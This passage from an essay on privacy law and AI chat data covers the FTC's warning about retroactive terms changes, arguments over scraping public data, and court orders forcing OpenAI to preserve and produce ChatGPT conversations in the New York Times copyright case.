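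| The author's own illness, in a link sent to one relative | Protected as sensitive data | Disputed | Presumed violation |
| Her mother's illness, in the same link | Protected, and the daughter can't waive this | Possibly exempt | Presumed violation |
| A conversation that she never shared | Protected | Protected | Depends on what the provider does with it |

### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

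US federal law protects users mainly from companies that break their promises. In February 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms could be unfair or deceptive. They gave the example of a company that starts sharing people's data or using it to train AI, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

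The FTC had acted on this principle before. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' details, but it rented them to marketers and then changed its policy to permit this. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar complaint against a genetic-testing company, 1Health.io, over a retroactive change to its privacy policy.

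The warning fits contextual integrity well when a company has made a promise, because it holds the company to the transmission principle under which people gave their information. Anthropic avoided most of the problem by presenting its new terms to every user in a pop-up. But a provider that has trained on chats from the start has no earlier promise to break, even if its users know little about the training.

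### *The Great Scrape* and the case for open access

The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog attack the exemption for public data more directly. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), they argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every main principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Scrapers usually collect everything without telling the people concerned, and decide later how to use it. Solove and Hartzog think scrapers have escaped the consequences largely by acting as if anyone may take public data, although privacy law often does protect information that other people can see. They accept that search engines, archives and researchers also need to scrape, and would judge scraping by whether it serves the public interest.

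Defenders of open access worry about who would gain the power to refuse it. In their best-known case, LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a small analytics company, from scraping its members' public profiles. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this scraping probably did not violate the national anti-hacking law. It warned that platforms might create "information monopolies" if they could decide who may collect public data. Aquino and colleagues made a related argument for collecting Discord messages, and it is a good reason not to let platforms decide. However, the ruling did not give scrapers a general licence, because a district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

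The argument about monopolies in the LinkedIn case concerns two companies competing over a third person's data. LinkedIn members also write their profiles for strangers, such as recruiters, so the case offers little support for copying a link that somebody sent to a relative. A public-interest test could treat profiles and shared links differently, but it would need a fairly strict definition of the public interest. The Cologne judges counted the EU's ambition to lead the world in AI in Meta's favour, and nearly any developer could make a similar claim.

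### ChatGPT conversations as evidence in the New York Times case

Courts can also force a company to keep or hand over conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted OpenAI's logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. The publishers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to erase the evidence. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or businesses with zero data retention. One user asked to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused the request and said that preserving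 documents for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep those it had already preserved.

The publishers had sought a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search those 20 million and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

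OpenAI had said that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 that were relevant. The judges considered the others relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it replaces newspapers. They thought users were adequately protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could read it. OpenAI compared the demand to disclosing secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein rejected the comparison because users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI.

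That distinction is fair in that nobody wiretapped the users, but "voluntarily" has the same weakness here as in the defence of ShareChat. Users chose to share their words with OpenAI, but the order sent them to lawyers and experts working for newspapers. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipients changed, and legal compulsion replaced the user's choice as the transmission principle.

Such a change isn't automatically a violation. Courts have long required businesses to produce records, and a publisher could hardly prove its case if the defendant alone chose the evidence. The publishers also had a good reason to distrust a keyword search, which could miss an article that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The protective order is a real advantage over WildChat or ShareChat, which anyone can download. Still, a story can identify its author after the names are gone, and the sample was large enough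 to include many regular users. If it contained one conversation in a thousand, someone who had held 500 would have a

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of appearing in it at least once.

A less intrusive arrangement seems possible. The publishers' experts could have run their own searches on OpenAI's computers, read a much smaller random sample to check what the searches missed, and taken only the relevant conversations. Stein held that the law did not require Wang to choose the least burdensome option, but a European regulator judging a developer's legitimate interest would have to ask whether a less intrusive method existed.

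Users could do very little about either order. Switching off training made no difference, and the first order suspended deletion. A provider's promise to erase chats after 30 days therefore holds only until a judge orders it to keep them. Shorter retention still reduces what exists when a judge issues an order, but the provider would have nothing to preserve only if it never received a readable copy.
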